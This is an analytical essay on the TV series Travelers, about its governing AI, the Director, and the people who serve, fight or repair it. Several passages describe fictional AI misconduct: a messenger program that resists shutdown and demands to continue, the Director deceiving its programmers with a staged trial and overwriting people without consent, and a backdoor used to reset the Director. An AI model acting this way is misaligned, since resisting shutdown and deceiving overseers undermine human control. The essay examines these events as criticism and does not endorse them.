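For years, 001 captured teams of travelers, tied them to wheelchairs and had them questioned through a screen about their missions. Screenphiles' *Where Travelers Stumbled* (2022) describes this as an effort to stop them from discovering him. In "Jacob", a construction crew finds four of the bodies. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 3* (2017), Boyd, a loyal traveler, had always assumed that the Director was making teams disappear, but she kept working for it.

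Metawitches later accuses the Director of allowing the killings. But Jacob Ward, the only survivor of the murdered team, says the Director ordered them to investigate the disappearances and the kidnappers found them first. His team had traced the buildings to a single conglomerate, but a sniper shoots him before he can name Ingram as its owner.

001 and MacLaren then prepare to attack each other, but child messengers order both to stop. The Faction probably sent these messages, given Jenny's confession and the fact that the Director was offline. The wording supports this, since the Director had told 001 to kill himself, while the new message tells him only to leave MacLaren's team alone. The Faction still needed Philip for the plague, and it may already have had plans for 001.

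In "001", Traveler 001 takes five hostages to cover his escape: Kat, David, Jeff, Grace and Philip's lawyer friend Ray. He first demands a filmed confession from MacLaren. When he finds that someone has tampered with it, he demands one from every member of the team and threatens to kill all the hostages, according to MetaFilter. In Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 12*, MacLaren says on camera that he is "one of thousands of travelers around the world." The confessions expose the whole programme and ruin several relationships, but 001 wants them mainly as a distraction. While the team deals with the crisis, he uses the machine he tricked Simon into building to move into the body of his therapist, Katrina Perrow. By the time the Director overwrites Ingram's body, 001 has left it.

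001 joins the Faction in "Perrow" because he needs another body. Its members crash into Perrow's car to capture him, and her body is too badly injured to survive. According to Metawitches, they offer him a new host and an army to lead. He accepts in order to stay alive, which is also why he ran down the stairs in 2001.

### A new ruler for the rebels

The Faction began by rejecting rule by a machine, but it ends up following 001, who is arguably another ruler without a body. He has none of his own and keeps taking other people's until the finale, when he uploads his mind to the internet.

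How the Faction got its leader fits this reading. According to MovieMaps' *700 Vernon Drive as Carly's House*, a page about filming locations, Faction members tell 001 that he was their leader in their timeline. If so, they took their leader from the historical record, much as the Director picks a host, rather than choosing him on his merits.

The Faction had also copied the Director's methods before 001 joined. It sent orders through children and gave no reasons. If the orders in "11:27" came from the Faction, it also killed Abby Paris by speaking through her, as the Director had killed Irene. MacLaren's team lived under both the Director and the Faction and couldn't tell them apart. Metawitches similarly argues that in the third season both treat people as disposable.

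But the comparison has limits, because 001 uploads himself only after the Faction has carried out its main attacks, and there is no sign that its members wanted him to. He is also human, so they can follow him without contradicting their belief that people should make the decisions. That belief is weak because it doesn't settle which people should decide or how anyone could remove them. The Travelers Wiki noted after the first season that nobody had explained what kind of government would replace the Director. 001 takes the Director's place without an election or a programme, and he has spent the whole story trying to save himself rather than humanity, which is the Director's purpose.

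## Can the people who built the Director correct it?

The Faction wants to replace the Director, but the programmers who built it would rather repair it. Its lead programmer, Grace (Traveler 0027), and another of the programmers, Ellis (Traveler 0014), reach the twenty-first century in "Marcy", near the end of the first season. Both know the Director is a program with limits, and Ellis has written code that can get past its defences.

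### A colleague or a god

Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 7* (2018) describes MacLaren, Carly and Marcy pressing against a laboratory window to watch Trevor talk to the Director, which MacLaren finds incredible. Trevor and Grace have both talked to it before, and Metawitches thinks they regard it as a valued colleague because they are older than it is. A commenter on the recap thinks the Director never expected the younger travelers' reverence, and suggests that human leaders may have encouraged the reverence to prevent mass suicide as life in the shelters got worse.

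Grace gives her own view in the same episode, "Trevor", while persuading Trevor to accept treatment for an illness. "The Director needs programmers, people to collaborate," she says. She claims that the Director lets his team break so many protocols because it is in awe of how often they have succeeded against the odds. The Director doesn't confirm this, but it would help explain why MacLaren kept his command after disobeying in "Bishop".

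Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3*, an essay about Grace, credits her with a version of the Grand Plan in which people make the hard moral decisions. But Grace tends to make those decisions herself, without consulting the people they affect, as she did when she reset the Director.

### How the reset worked

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that bypasses its normal security. The code that Ellis is hiding from the Faction is a backdoor into the Director. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 11* (2017) quotes him saying he wants to hide it "so it's useless." Grace wants to use it and promises to destroy it as soon as she is done, a promise MetaFilter also records.

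Grace tells the team that she has come to save Marcy, which is true, but she also intends to send something to the future. Reloading Marcy's original mind into her host's damaged brain requires a second transfer from the future. A transfer briefly creates what Grace calls a quantum bridge between the two periods, and she plans to use this one to send something back.

At Ellis's farm, Grace shows Marcy code on a screen while they chat about how transfers work. Marcy can't look away. When she asks what it was, Grace calls it "just a calibration test of sorts." Over dinner, Grace explains that the reload will erase Marcy's memories of the present, and Marcy asks to see David before deciding. Marcy is still waiting for him to come home when the transfer begins.

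As her original mind arrives, the code she saw crosses the bridge into the future as visual information. There it acts as a virus, using Ellis's backdoor to restart the Director. Grace compares this to pressing Control-Alt-Delete.

Grace said the Faction was about to corrupt the Director and gain control of the past. Jenny later supported this account when she confessed that the reset had ended the Faction's ability to send minds back. But Metawitches thought Grace was overconfident and had no apparent plan to protect the Director while it was offline. The Faction shut down the Director's reactor and spread the plague before anyone could restore the Director. Grace's reset prevented a permanent takeover but left the Director defenceless for a time, and she took that risk without consulting anyone.

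When the team finds out, Marcy accuses Grace of using her. Grace replies that she saved Marcy and is saving the Director, and asks why nobody is grateful. According to MetaFilter, Marcy tells MacLaren in "17 Minutes" that she has learned her earlier self didn't want the reload. She also suspects that Grace left out some of what made her who she was.

The reset created another danger because the code stayed in Marcy's mind. Ellis had come to hide the code and Grace had promised to destroy it, but now anyone who could extract it from Marcy could use it to get into the Director. At the end of the third season, 001 gives Grace a truth serum to learn how to extract the code, and the threat lasts until Marcy's death.

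### The trial of Traveler 0027

In "Traveler 0027", the Director summons Grace, MacLaren, Marcy and Trevor to a hearing in a church without telling them who is on trial. The judges are three of Grace's fellow programmers, who are Traveler 009, presiding as the Speaker, 0017 and 0029. They charge Grace, who is Traveler 0027, with conspiracy against the Director and the high crime of interrupting the Grand Plan. In neither charge do they mention the original Grace Day, whom 0027 killed by taking her body, although Microsoft's synopsis lists an overwriting among the reasons for the trial.

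Trevor tries to take the blame for the four-hour halt in transfers, but the judges keep their attention on 0027. He had kidnapped Grace Day to keep her from becoming a host, and 0027 had stopped the whole programme until she could locate Grace again.

0029 then questions Marcy about the reload and suggests that Grace removed her empathy. Grace says she removed only redundancies, and calls him practically a sociopath. Marcy says dying would have been her own choice, and Grace answers, "Life is precious, and so are skilled operatives in the field." Metawitches warns against trusting 0029's claims about Marcy's brain, given what he turns out to be. But Marcy's complaint that Grace never got her consent doesn't depend on those claims.

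The next morning, the judges ask who could have corrupted the Director. Grace says it must have been an extremely skilled programmer. The Speaker asks who the best programmer is, and Grace can't resist saying that she is. The judges find her guilty. Their reasoning is poor, because being able to corrupt the Director isn't evidence of having done it, and the judges are also high-ranking programmers.

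Guards take Grace to a booth for sentencing, where the Director speaks to her. MetaFilter quotes it as saying, "You are one of four candidates, although the probability of guilt is negligible". The Director has staged the trial to find out which of the four programmers is the traitor.

Marcy testifies in front of 0029 that Grace showed her Ellis's code. Outside the church soon afterward, he offers to recover her lost memories and drives her to a room containing the quantum frame. Someone the team can't identify has already killed his accomplices. Marcy tells him she knows he only wants the code, and she has overpowered him by the time MacLaren's team reaches her. It is unclear how much she knew about the trap beforehand.

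Grace realises that the Director has humiliated her in public. The Director says it had hoped she would understand that this was necessary. It agrees that she has been punished enough and tells her, "I owe you my life." It says this only in private, and Metawitches doubts that the team will treat her any better afterwards.

The Director had a reasonable excuse for the deception, since 0029 was unlikely to go after the code if he knew he was a suspect. But the trial was useful only as a trap. The evidence against 0029 came from what he did outside the court. The court convicted Grace of a conspiracy she had no part in, and 009 and 0017, who were apparently loyal, agreed with the traitor.

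The other charge was better founded. Grace had interrupted the Grand Plan, and people died in Germany and England because she wanted a particular host. A court independent of the Director might have judged that offence separately from the conspiracy charge and considered what penalty it deserved. But the Director was the supposed victim, chose the judges and decided the sentence, so its gratitude determined the outcome.

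Donner's hearing had also been a trap. The Director carried out that verdict at once but ignored the one against Grace. The judges' decision takes effect only if the Director agrees with it. After two such hearings, a traveler would have good reason to doubt that any future summons was really for a trial.

### The messenger that wouldn't leave

In "Naomi", the Director loses control of a program it made. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 5* (2018) describes hackers in Eastern Europe attacking the Seaton nuclear power station. In the original history, the attack caused an explosion of radioactive steam that killed 9,000 people in the short term and ten times as many in the long term. The travelers assigned to prevent it have failed, but Naomi Gillen, a twelve-year-old on a school trip, is inside the station. The Director sends her a messenger program that can learn from the hackers'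 countermeasures. She walks into the control room, restores the system and collapses.

A messenger program normally ends with a shut-off script that erases it from the child's brain. The one in Naomi keeps running, and at home she begins reciting computer code. Grace shows her the shut-off script as moving lights on a tablet, but Naomi starts reciting again that evening. Grace then tries a stronger kill switch, which sends Naomi into convulsions.

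Back at the base, Marcy injects Naomi with medical nanites meant for a scientist close to a breakthrough in turning seawater into drinking water. Grace programs the nanites to attack the messenger, but the messenger takes control of 32 per cent of them within an hour, according to the Travelers Wiki.

009 comes to help and sets the nanites against each other. Naomi bites Trevor as the team holds her down. After Marcy shocks Naomi's heart, the program is gone from her brain, but it has moved into Trevor's.

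Carly has already asked whether the Director made a mistake. Grace at first defends it by pointing out that the disaster didn't happen. She says the Director took a calculated risk and "mistakenly created an outlier." She and Trevor think that stopping the hackers took so long that the program had time to develop beyond the Director's control. The Director can't simply kill the program, because it counts as a form of life.

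Grace tells the program that it and Trevor can both survive, and the team takes it to Teslia's laboratory to speak to the Director through Ilsa. The program says it wants to continue and will find another host if necessary. The Director offers it a place within itself, where the program can go on learning for as long as the Director exists. "I offer this gift in recompense for my error," the Director says. The program asks whether it will feel the same. The Director says it won't, because it will think far faster, and the program accepts. MetaFilter adds that the Director removes both minds from Trevor's body, separates them and sends Trevor's back.

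The Director admits its error with unusual frankness, but to the program rather than to Naomi or Trevor, who nearly died because of the error. It also corrects the error by its own choice. Grace's technical remedies all fail, and she helps by getting the two machines to negotiate.

Grace's failure also weakens the idea that the Director's builders could always repair it. She had the correct shut-off script for the program the Director sent, but the program had changed within a few days. The Director has been running for far longer, so she may not know how it has changed since she worked on it.

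### Trevor's agreement

Some time after the two minds are separated, Trevor begins to freeze in place. He freezes once while aiming a missile launcher at a plane full of anthrax, and another team has to shoot the plane down. He has temporal displacement aphasia, which makes him think a second has passed when it may have been minutes, and eventually he will freeze for good. The only previous case was his wife, who, like him, had lived in several bodies. The Director tells him that the extraction probably brought the disease on early, and Trevor says it spent half of their conversation apologising.

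The two of them agree that the Director will overwrite him in 36 hours and give his young body to a new engineer. Trevor watched his wife disappear for moments, then hours, then days, and wants to spare his friends the same experience. Grace would rather have the time with him, even if it is painful.

She revives a brain implant that Trevor began designing when his wife fell ill. The implant would end each episode with electrical signals and a drug, but nobody had managed to write software to predict the episodes. The team times his freezes, which last from 12 seconds to two hours, and Grace takes the data to Ilsa. Ilsa projects 70,000 further variations, and all fail. The Director interrupts to say more attempts will fail too. It says there is no permanent solution because of the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system never decreases. Grace and MacLaren reply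 that no human life is permanent and that they only want more time.

This exchange is good evidence for Grace's belief that the Director needs people to work with. The Director was right that it couldn't cure Trevor permanently, but his friends would have accepted much less than that.

According to MetaFilter, Grace next insists that taking a life is against the Director's programming. This argument is weaker, because the Director has already killed Ellis by speaking through him and has executed 0029. Either Grace is mistaken about the rule or the Director has found a way around it, and in both cases she seems to understand its limits less exactly than she claims. The Director answers that the plan was Trevor's idea and that he expressed doubts about the implant six minutes earlier, so it has evidently been listening to the team's base.

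Grace has the data she needs and goes ahead anyway. The team cuts the power, switches off its communication devices and takes the batteries out of the phones so the Director can't get a TELL for Trevor. Marcy then implants the device in Trevor's brain. He had agreed to try it, but later told Philip he might not want to use it, and he was frozen when the others made the final decision.

When Trevor wakes up, he says the decision was his. At Grace's trial, Marcy had said almost the same about her own reload, yet she has just operated on him without his final consent. Trevor says they have made him break a solemn agreement and taken away his last contribution. Grace calls him a hypocrite, because he once kidnapped Grace Day to save her from being overwritten. Trevor switches the power back on and waits for the Director to take him, but nothing happens.

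Trevor's teammates hope they have changed the Director's mind, but he suspects that the implant has made his body useless as a host. The episode doesn't settle who is right, but the Director can't be sparing Trevor out of respect for his wishes, because Trevor has just renewed his offer. Metawitches points out that more than 150,000 people die every day, so the Director could easily do without this one body. Sci-Fi TV Rewatch's *Episode 286 Travelers S03E07 Trevor* (2019) calls the implant a "temporary cure", and Trevor is still having episodes of his condition in the finale.

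### Which corrections needed the Director's consent?

Of these interventions, only the reset clearly changed the Director without its permission. The Metawitches essay disputes this, arguing that the Director could have stopped Grace from leaving the future and wanted her in the present. But the Director's later thanks to Grace would make just as much sense if it had learned only afterwards what she had done for it.

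The reset was also a limited correction, because it protected the Director from the Faction but didn't change the Director's goals or give anyone a say in its decisions. Once the Director was running again, it went back to giving orders without explaining them and overwriting people who opposed it.

The operation on Trevor blocked one of the Director's decisions, though perhaps only while the power was off. The implant may have made his body unusable as a host, putting him beyond the Director's reach, or the Director may have changed its mind and let him live. In "Naomi" it chose to make amends, and at Grace's trial it used people to find a traitor but kept the power to ignore their verdict.

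The programmers couldn't safely reset the Director routinely, either. Ellis's code would work for anyone who obtained it, and one of the four programmers the Director suspected really was a traitor. 0029 or 001 could use the code as Grace had unless the Director closed the backdoor, but then its builders would lose their one proven means of overruling it. A rule requiring several programmers to agree before anyone used the code might have reduced the danger of misuse, but nobody in the series proposes one.

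## Does the Director's plan work?

The travelers complete their mission to prevent Helios, which Netflix's synopsis calls their "primary mission", halfway through the first season, but it isn't enough to prevent the fall. The Director had calculated that it would be. In "Helios 685", MacLaren tells his team, "Prevent Helios, and we prevent the beginning of the fall," and adds that this calculation started the whole programme.

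### Deflecting the asteroid

In the original history, astronomers detect the asteroid Helios 685 sixteen months before it hits the Atlantic, too late to stop it. The wave destroys most of the eastern seaboard, and the world never recovers from the shortages and wars that follow. The travelers plan to push the asteroid off course with a laser on the roof of a laboratory. The laser runs on antimatter made by a physicist there, Dr Delaney, and firing it will blow up the building.

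The Director sends about fourteen travelers as reinforcements, in the bodies of elderly cult members who were about to poison themselves by the sea. An expired passport holds up their bus at the border. Meanwhile Major Gleason, who wants antimatter for weapons, has detained Delaney, and the antimatter chamber opens only with a scan of her eye. MacLaren frees her by pulling rank. Gleason follows them back with his soldiers, who kill most of the travelers and then shoot Bloom, the senior engineer, before she can turn the key that fires the laser.

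The Director then overwrites the soldiers in the room one at a time, and Gleason shoots each new arrival. When only he is left, he turns the gun on himself, but he has run out of bullets. A traveler arrives in his body and turns the key. Metawitches asked two questions that the episode doesn't answer well: why the first traveler to take over a soldier didn't shoot the others, and why the Director hadn't started sooner, while Bloom was still alive.

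The team watches the explosion from a van. Delaney asks how they will know whether it worked, and MacLaren says he isn't sure it did, because they are all still there. They had expected that they might never be born if history were repaired.

His test is a poor one because the team still remembers Shelter 41's collapse, even though history has changed and the shelter no longer collapses. The travelers themselves could therefore have saved the world without disappearing. Metawitches suggested instead that some other disaster had driven people underground, so the same people were still born. That may also be true, but it doesn't explain why the team remembers a different past from later arrivals.

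The Director sacrificed dozens of its agents to prevent Helios, even though success was supposed to make the Director unnecessary or end its existence. That counts against a suspicion Metawitches raised when discussing a later episode, that the Director wouldn't want to improve the world that much.

### Why the future stayed bad

In "Grace", Traveler 0027 remarks in passing that Helios "had basically no effect on the future". Other arrivals are gloomier because the survivors are now divided over the Director. TV Tropes describes the change as "It gets worse (maybe)". The "maybe" is fair because the people of Shelter 41 are alive, and most people would count that as an improvement even if many in the shelter oppose the Director.

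In the finale, "Protocol Omega", MacLaren explains the collapse to Stevenson, the director of the FBI. He says the turning point comes in the 2010s, when climate change becomes unstoppable. The plagues, he says, come from melting polar ice, which releases ancient diseases that nobody is immune to. He admits that he doesn't know why stopping Helios didn't prevent all this.

His own account suggests one reason, which is that the asteroid and climate change lead by different routes to the same shortages and wars, so blocking one route leaves the other open. Suppose a civilisation faces three independent dangers and has an even chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving all three is one in eight. Removing one danger completely raises that to one in four, so the civilisation will still probably collapse. If one of the remaining dangers is almost certain to be fatal, removing another hardly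 helps.

The Director would also have had difficulty foreseeing this. Its original records came from a world that an asteroid had hit, so they could show how that world collapsed but not what would have happened without the impact. The Director could get records of a world without the impact only by preventing the impact.

The Director's method may also be unsuited to the problem. A traveler arrives at one place and time, which is useful against a bomb or an asteroid. But climate change comes from what billions of people do over decades, so no agent could stop it at a single moment. David, Marcy's partner, argues that the future can be saved only by convincing people in the present to preserve the planet, instead of trying to do it for them. Rowles (2018) adopts this argument in *'Travelers' Season 3 (and That Ending, Explained)* and concludes that the Faction has a point when it calls the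 programme futile. But David's argument doesn't support the Faction, which doesn't try to convince anyone in the present either.

### The singularity engine

In "Archive", the travelers face a danger that exists only because they stopped Helios. The physicists Samantha Burns and Amanda Myers, who would otherwise have died, are about to publish the theory behind the singularity engine. Traveler 7189 persuades Burns not to publish it.

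The engine's appeal is its efficiency. Philip tells Yates, MacLaren's FBI partner, that a nuclear power plant is 0.08 per cent efficient and the sun's core 0.7 per cent, while drawing energy from a spinning black hole could in theory reach 29 per cent. But the engine's burst of gamma rays would also strip away the ozone layer, so even people who survived the burst would die. MetaFilter also describes the result as the end of civilisation.

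This is the Director's method at its best. The Director could not have read about the engine before the travelers deflected Helios, but once the records changed, it found the new disaster twenty years ahead and prevented it with a conversation. Yates had assumed the travelers would assassinate both scientists.

A viewer on MetaFilter objected to suppressing the technology and hoping that nobody else discovers it, instead of finding a way to make it safe. If a few people can understand the mathematics, one of them might work it out independently. The objection is stronger because climate change is still coming. A safe version of the engine could have replaced the fuels that cause it, so the mission may have removed a solution to one catastrophe while preventing another. Perhaps no safe version is possible, but nobody in the episode raises the question.

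The Director can keep making corrections like this only if it finds each new danger in time. The programme's worst enemies, the Faction and Traveler 001, owe their lives to the Director, and it has been slower to deal with them.

### Protocol Omega

After the Faction's bombs go off in London, Shanghai and Moscow, the Director declares Protocol Omega through the dying David, which ends its involvement in this timeline.

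Trevor takes this calmly. Metawitches quotes him telling Jeff that the Director has "probably abandoned millions of timelines" and that most of them probably contain some version of the team. Jeff reasonably answers that he lives in this one. The speaker is actually an enemy, Traveler 001, who has taken over Jeff's body and is sitting among the people hunting him.

In the same disguise, 001 tells Marcy that nothing the Director has done has made any difference. He has strong reasons to lie, and he hasn't seen the future since before the programme began. MacLaren tells Stevenson much the same thing, and he is a better witness because he is so loyal.

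The others find it hard to stop being travelers. Boyd, who trained as a doctor but lives as a police officer, doesn't know what to do with herself. Carly wonders whether she should have stayed in the future and had a family, as her sisters did. When a girl steps in front of MacLaren's car and recites some coordinates, he insists on following them, even though he knows the Director has sent its last messenger. The FBI has staged the encounter to find out what Protocol Omega means. The man waiting at the marina claims to be 001, but MacLaren and Trevor nearly laugh at him.

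Russia and China blame the United States because the uranium came from an American mine and the only bomb anyone stopped was on American soil. MacLaren speaks to their leaders by video and is close to a deal to share future technology when other minds take over the leaders as he watches. The same happens to the American president and cabinet. Soon every phone shows a missile alert. MacLaren guesses that Russian and Chinese generals had standing orders to launch if travelers overwrote their leaders.

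Metawitches infers that the Faction got control of the transfer equipment in the future after the Director gave up on this history. If so, the Director helped cause the war by leaving its most dangerous technology to people who were ready to use it on heads of state.

Meanwhile 001 kidnaps Marcy to get the backdoor code, which is still in her mind. At Teslia's laboratory, he promises her that the Director will be disabled for good and "the future belongs to humanity." She replies that he means the Faction, led by him. She pretends to agree to the procedure, then grabs a guard's gun. She can't be sure of escaping, and others in the Faction would keep looking for the code, so she shoots herself. 001 then uploads his mind into Ilsa and from there to the internet. Copies of him spread to servers all over the world, where he can wait for the Director to be built.

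### The way back to 2001

Philip has been seeing several timelines at once, but when the rest of the team reaches the laboratory, he sees only one. He says that timeline will end unless one of the team goes back to before 001 arrived. Trevor objects that nobody can arrive earlier than the most recent traveler.

Grace says a jump of up to twenty years is safe because the distortion of space-time is proportional to the distance travelled in time. MacLaren's jump covers 17 years, while a jump from the Director's time, 2449, to 2001 covers 448. By her rule, his jump causes less than 4 per cent as much distortion. Metawitches compares his jump to a ripple from a toy boat among waves a foot high.

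Nobody has mentioned this exception before, which makes it convenient, but it doesn't contradict earlier episodes, because every transfer that the limit prevented would have come from the distant future. The team also has the machine that 001 tricked Simon into building and a computer powerful enough to run it, neither of which it had in "17 Minutes".

The exception raises the question of why they go back so far, which nobody discusses while the missiles are in the air. A jump of a few days might have saved David, Marcy and three cities, but it would have left 001 at large and the Director still running a programme that wasn't working.

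They need an exact TELL, and MacLaren knows one from when his host met Kat, at Whytecliff Park at 3 p.m. on 18 August 2001. He acknowledges that using it will kill the original MacLaren seventeen years early. When he tells Yates there is still hope, she answers, "You people didn't stop the collapse of civilization. If anything, you sped it up."

She is right about the history she lives in. The war begins with bombs planted by the Faction, whose leader is the first traveler, 001. Neither he nor the Faction would be there without the programme. Doux Reviews raises the possibility that the programme also caused the original collapse. It can't have been the only cause, because 001 came from a ruined future before anyone else had travelled, and no traveler caused the asteroid.

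In 2001, MacLaren finds Kat waiting for her fiancé, John, who is an hour late on her birthday. He suggests that she give John another chance, and walks away. Early in September he hands Samantha Burns an envelope marked "Helios". At 8:33 a.m. on 11 September he emails the Director from Anthony Corrigan's office in the World Trade Center. Inverse and Metawitches both give the text of the email as "Traveler program will fail. Do not send 001." The computer is still working at this point, though it will be frozen when 001 needs it.

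On a bus some years later, the original Marcy, a nurse whom 001 has never injured, starts talking to David. Then a screen lists version one of the traveler programme as a failure, and version two begins.

Some viewers have looked for hidden changes in these scenes. The tower scene ends at least ten minutes before the plane is due, so it doesn't show whether the attack happens in the new history. A reviewer at Doux Reviews wonders whether it does, because no plane hits the tower.

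### Does the Director admit its mistake?

The screen shows that the Director has marked the whole programme as failed, based on the word of one agent it has not yet sent. The Director doesn't describe the result as partial or blame the Faction.

That last detail makes the admission odd, because the Director that receives the email has never overwritten anyone in the past or ordered a killing there. It is accepting that a plan it was about to try won't work, which is easier than giving up a plan after years of effort and thousands of deaths. It probably believes the message because it came from the office the Director had chosen for 001's confirmation, and few people could have known to write to it from there.

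The Director also seems to take only part of MacLaren's advice. He tells it that the programme will fail, and it starts the programme again. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* suggests that he may have hoped his two warnings would produce a future that never needed the Director. Climate change makes that unlikely, so another attempt is reasonable. But his eight-word email doesn't explain what went wrong, so the Director won't learn from it about the Faction, the false records or the danger of blinding itself by relying on archives. Unless MacLaren sends more information, version two could repeat most of version one's mistakes.

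There is a stronger case that the older Director, which declared Protocol Omega, admitted its mistake, because its last act may have been to let people undo everything it had done. Before it fell silent, it had been loading a huge program into Ilsa at night. Grace realises that this is the program for transferring minds and concludes that the Director expected the team to think of going back in time and sent what they would need.

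Grace tends to think well of the Director, and in the same episode she says twice that she had expected it to stop 001, which it didn't. But the program is real, and she can see what it is for without trusting anyone's intentions. The Director also had a good reason not to explain, because 001 was in the room, in Jeff's body, when the Director spoke through David, and he would have heard any instructions too.

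### Has the old world gone?

If the Director planned the escape, it still left a world in the middle of a nuclear war. How bad that is depends on what happens to a history when somebody changes it.

SciFi TV Rewatch's *Episode 289 Travelers S03E10 Protocol Omega* (2019) describes the old timeline as abandoned and MacLaren's jump as the start of a new one. Trevor talks about timelines in the same way. On this reading, the missiles land and Yates, Carly and everyone else die in a timeline the Director has stopped trying to help. MacLaren's jump would give a better chance only to the people in the new timeline, who are different people from those who died.

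Rowles, by contrast, thinks the email erases the old timeline completely. On this reading, the deaths in the war are undone, along with everything else that happened in the three seasons. Marcy and David can meet again, but this Marcy isn't the traveler he fell in love with. Den of Geek asks whether that is enough, though it says David may be better off.

The series has evidence both for multiple timelines and for a single history that gets rewritten. Philip sees other versions of his friends' lives, including one in which Marcy shows David a positive pregnancy test, and these seem to be histories that continue somewhere. But most missions, including the repeated rescue in "17 Minutes", work as if the travelers keep revising a single history. Philip's last vision also suggests that the alternatives have run out. Trevor estimates that there are millions of timelines, but he doesn't explain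 how he would know.

Protocol Omega was an abandonment while it lasted. The Director sent no help to the bombed cities for two days, and it had already let David die without sending a medical team. Marcy says she is "done" with the Director before she learns of any way back.

### Was it all a simulation?

Den of Geek reports a theory, popular on Reddit, that the three seasons were a simulation. In this theory, the Director ran version one as a prediction, saw it fail within nanoseconds and never sent anyone. This would explain the computer screen and how the Director can start again even though it can't send travelers back past the latest arrival.

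Den of Geek answers the last point. In the new history, the Director never sent 001 or anyone after him, so there are no arrivals to block it. MacLaren did arrive on 18 August 2001, however, and if his short jump counts, version two can't begin before then. Version two would still have more than three weeks that version one didn't have.

Much of the series would also be strange if its world were a simulation. A machine running the world as a program could look at any part of it, yet the Director needs cameras and bags of blood to learn what its agents have done, and doesn't know that one of its hosts is a murderer. A supporter of the theory could reply that a realistic simulation would have to include the Director's ignorance. But then the theory would be impossible to test, because the simulated world would look exactly like the real one.

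Rowles makes a milder comparison, calling events "basically a computer simulation" from the Director's point of view, because it can keep trying until it succeeds. This could be true even if everyone in version one was real. The comparison is also more troubling, because a planner that expects another attempt has less reason to care how many people die in the current one.

### What Wright said in 2022

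Brad Wright described what might have come next while answering fans' questions on Reddit on 7 December 2022. The Companion quotes him as saying that MacLaren's letter was meant to stop Helios and also kept Burns from creating the singularity engine. The letter would therefore achieve the goals of two of version one's most important missions.

MacLaren's letter would also prevent the impact with far less effort and loss of life. In version one, the Director waited until eighteen months before the impact and then relied on a secret laser and a great many deaths. In 2001, MacLaren tells a capable scientist what is coming seventeen years ahead. This supports David's view that people in the present should have the chance to save themselves, although only Wright has said that the letter works, and the show never confirms it.

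Wright thought MacLaren would then have looked for the others, introduced Carly to the FBI, stopped Trevor from dying in the cage fight, got Philip off heroin, and befriended David and Marcy. Since no travelers have arrived in this history, Carly, Trevor, Philip and Marcy would be the original people, whom MacLaren knows only as his friends' hosts. Each time he saved one of them, he would break Protocol 3 and deprive the Director of a host it had used before.

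Wright also said he would love to make "a version 2 someday", a remark Scott also quotes. But his outline of the plot follows MacLaren and ends with "Then...?" before the Director has sent anyone.

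## What does the Director do to people who never agreed to its plan?

In Wright's outline of what came next, MacLaren sets out to help four strangers. In version one, the Director had looked up when those four people would die and sent MacLaren's friends to take over their bodies.

Most travelers chose to take part in the plan. In "Ilsa", according to Metawitches, Carly reminds Marcy that she won her place on the team over hundreds of other volunteers. Historians had less choice. In "001", Traveler 001 forces the team to record confessions, and Philip says in his, as transcribed on MetaFilter, that people with his specialty "are chosen as infants" and that some days he felt like an experiment. He may have wanted the work as an adult, but the Director had watched over him all his life to prepare him for it.

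The people of the twenty-first century have no choice at all, because they don't know that there is a plan.

### Were the hosts about to die anyway?

The usual defence of overwriting is that the traveler only takes the body of a host who was about to die. This is close to true in many cases. Philip's host was about to inject a fatal dose of heroin, and the roommate who might have stopped him was injecting one too.

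A recorded death is certain only if nobody prevents it. A traveler arrives in the host's body, drops the syringe or dodges the blow, and the body survives. Some hosts could have done the same with a few seconds' warning, which the Director could have sent by text or through a child. In "Aleksander", according to MetaFilter, the team refuses to save a man even after the Director has cancelled the transfer into his body.

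A loyal traveler could answer that a rescued host would do things nobody had planned for, while a traveler in the same body would follow the protocols. That may be a good reason to let hosts die for the sake of the plan, but a traveler who gives it is admitting that some of them could have lived.

Grace Day had already escaped her recorded death when Traveler 0027 took her body. Metawitches adds that 0027 passed up another available host to wait for one with a reason to be near Trevor. The Director did not make this choice, but it later let 0027 keep the body.

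An enemy can also use the Director's policy to finish a murder. At the start of the third season, 001 no longer needs Simon, the traveler who built the transfer machine. 001's henchmen lay Simon on a railway line in front of a train, and 001 tells him through a communication device in his neck to keep his eyes closed. Traveler 5069 arrives in Simon's body and jumps clear, so Simon might also have had time to escape if someone had told him to open his eyes. According to Metawitches, 001 tells 5069 that he couldn't bring himself to kill Simon, but knew that the Director "would have no such compunction."

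The television host in "Yates" is better protected than most people whom travelers overwrite. SciFi Stream's *Yates* describes him as a controversial figure who aims to expose the traveler network, and says MacLaren and his new FBI partner, Joanne Yates, have to protect him from threats. Somebody murdered him in the original history, but this time a traveler overwrites him first. His death was no longer certain once armed agents were guarding him, so the Director can't use the record of his murder to justify taking his body.

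Viewers disagree most about Jeff Conniker, the violent father of Carly's son. In "Perrow", he works out what the travelers are and confronts Carly with a gun, and Traveler 5416 overwrites him. 5416 later blames Carly, saying that by standing her ground she left the Director to choose between letting them both die and using Jeff as a host. Doux Reviews says that Carly deliberately set up the confrontation, knowing that the Director would probably overwrite Jeff before he could kill her.

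Metawitches rejects this and argues that the Director had always planned to use Jeff. Its main evidence is that 5416 had trained for the mission and practised being Jeff. That doesn't settle the matter, because the Director has centuries to prepare and could read about the confrontation, train somebody for months and still send him to the right second. Metawitches makes a more convincing point that 5416 knows little about Jeff's history with Carly and is in no position to blame her.

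The Director had reason to want Jeff gone, because he knew about the travelers and his body gave the programme an agent in the police. Nobody independent of the Director checked whether taking over his body was the only way to save Carly.

### The children who carry messages

Most child messengers lose only a few seconds, but Metawitches objects that they are often in danger before they deliver the message. Children step in front of moving cars or go out alone at night in rough parts of town. The reviewer thinks any tenderness towards children comes from the travelers, who assume that the Director shares it. Aleksander is the harshest example, since the Director spoke through him to tell the team to leave him to his killers.

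In "Naomi", the Director uses a twelve-year-old girl to stop an attack on a nuclear power station that would have killed thousands. Nobody asks Naomi first, though many people would accept some risk to one child to save so many. When the program stays in her brain, MacLaren tells her parents, falsely, that his team is there for a medical follow-up. Her father refuses to let them take her away, so his wife injects him with a sedative and introduces herself as Traveler 5322. She had called for help after her own team failed to cure the girl.

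She says Naomi is very important to her, and there is no reason to doubt it. She plans to think of something to tell her husband, who is fighting for his daughter and doesn't know he has already lost his wife.

### Living with a stranger

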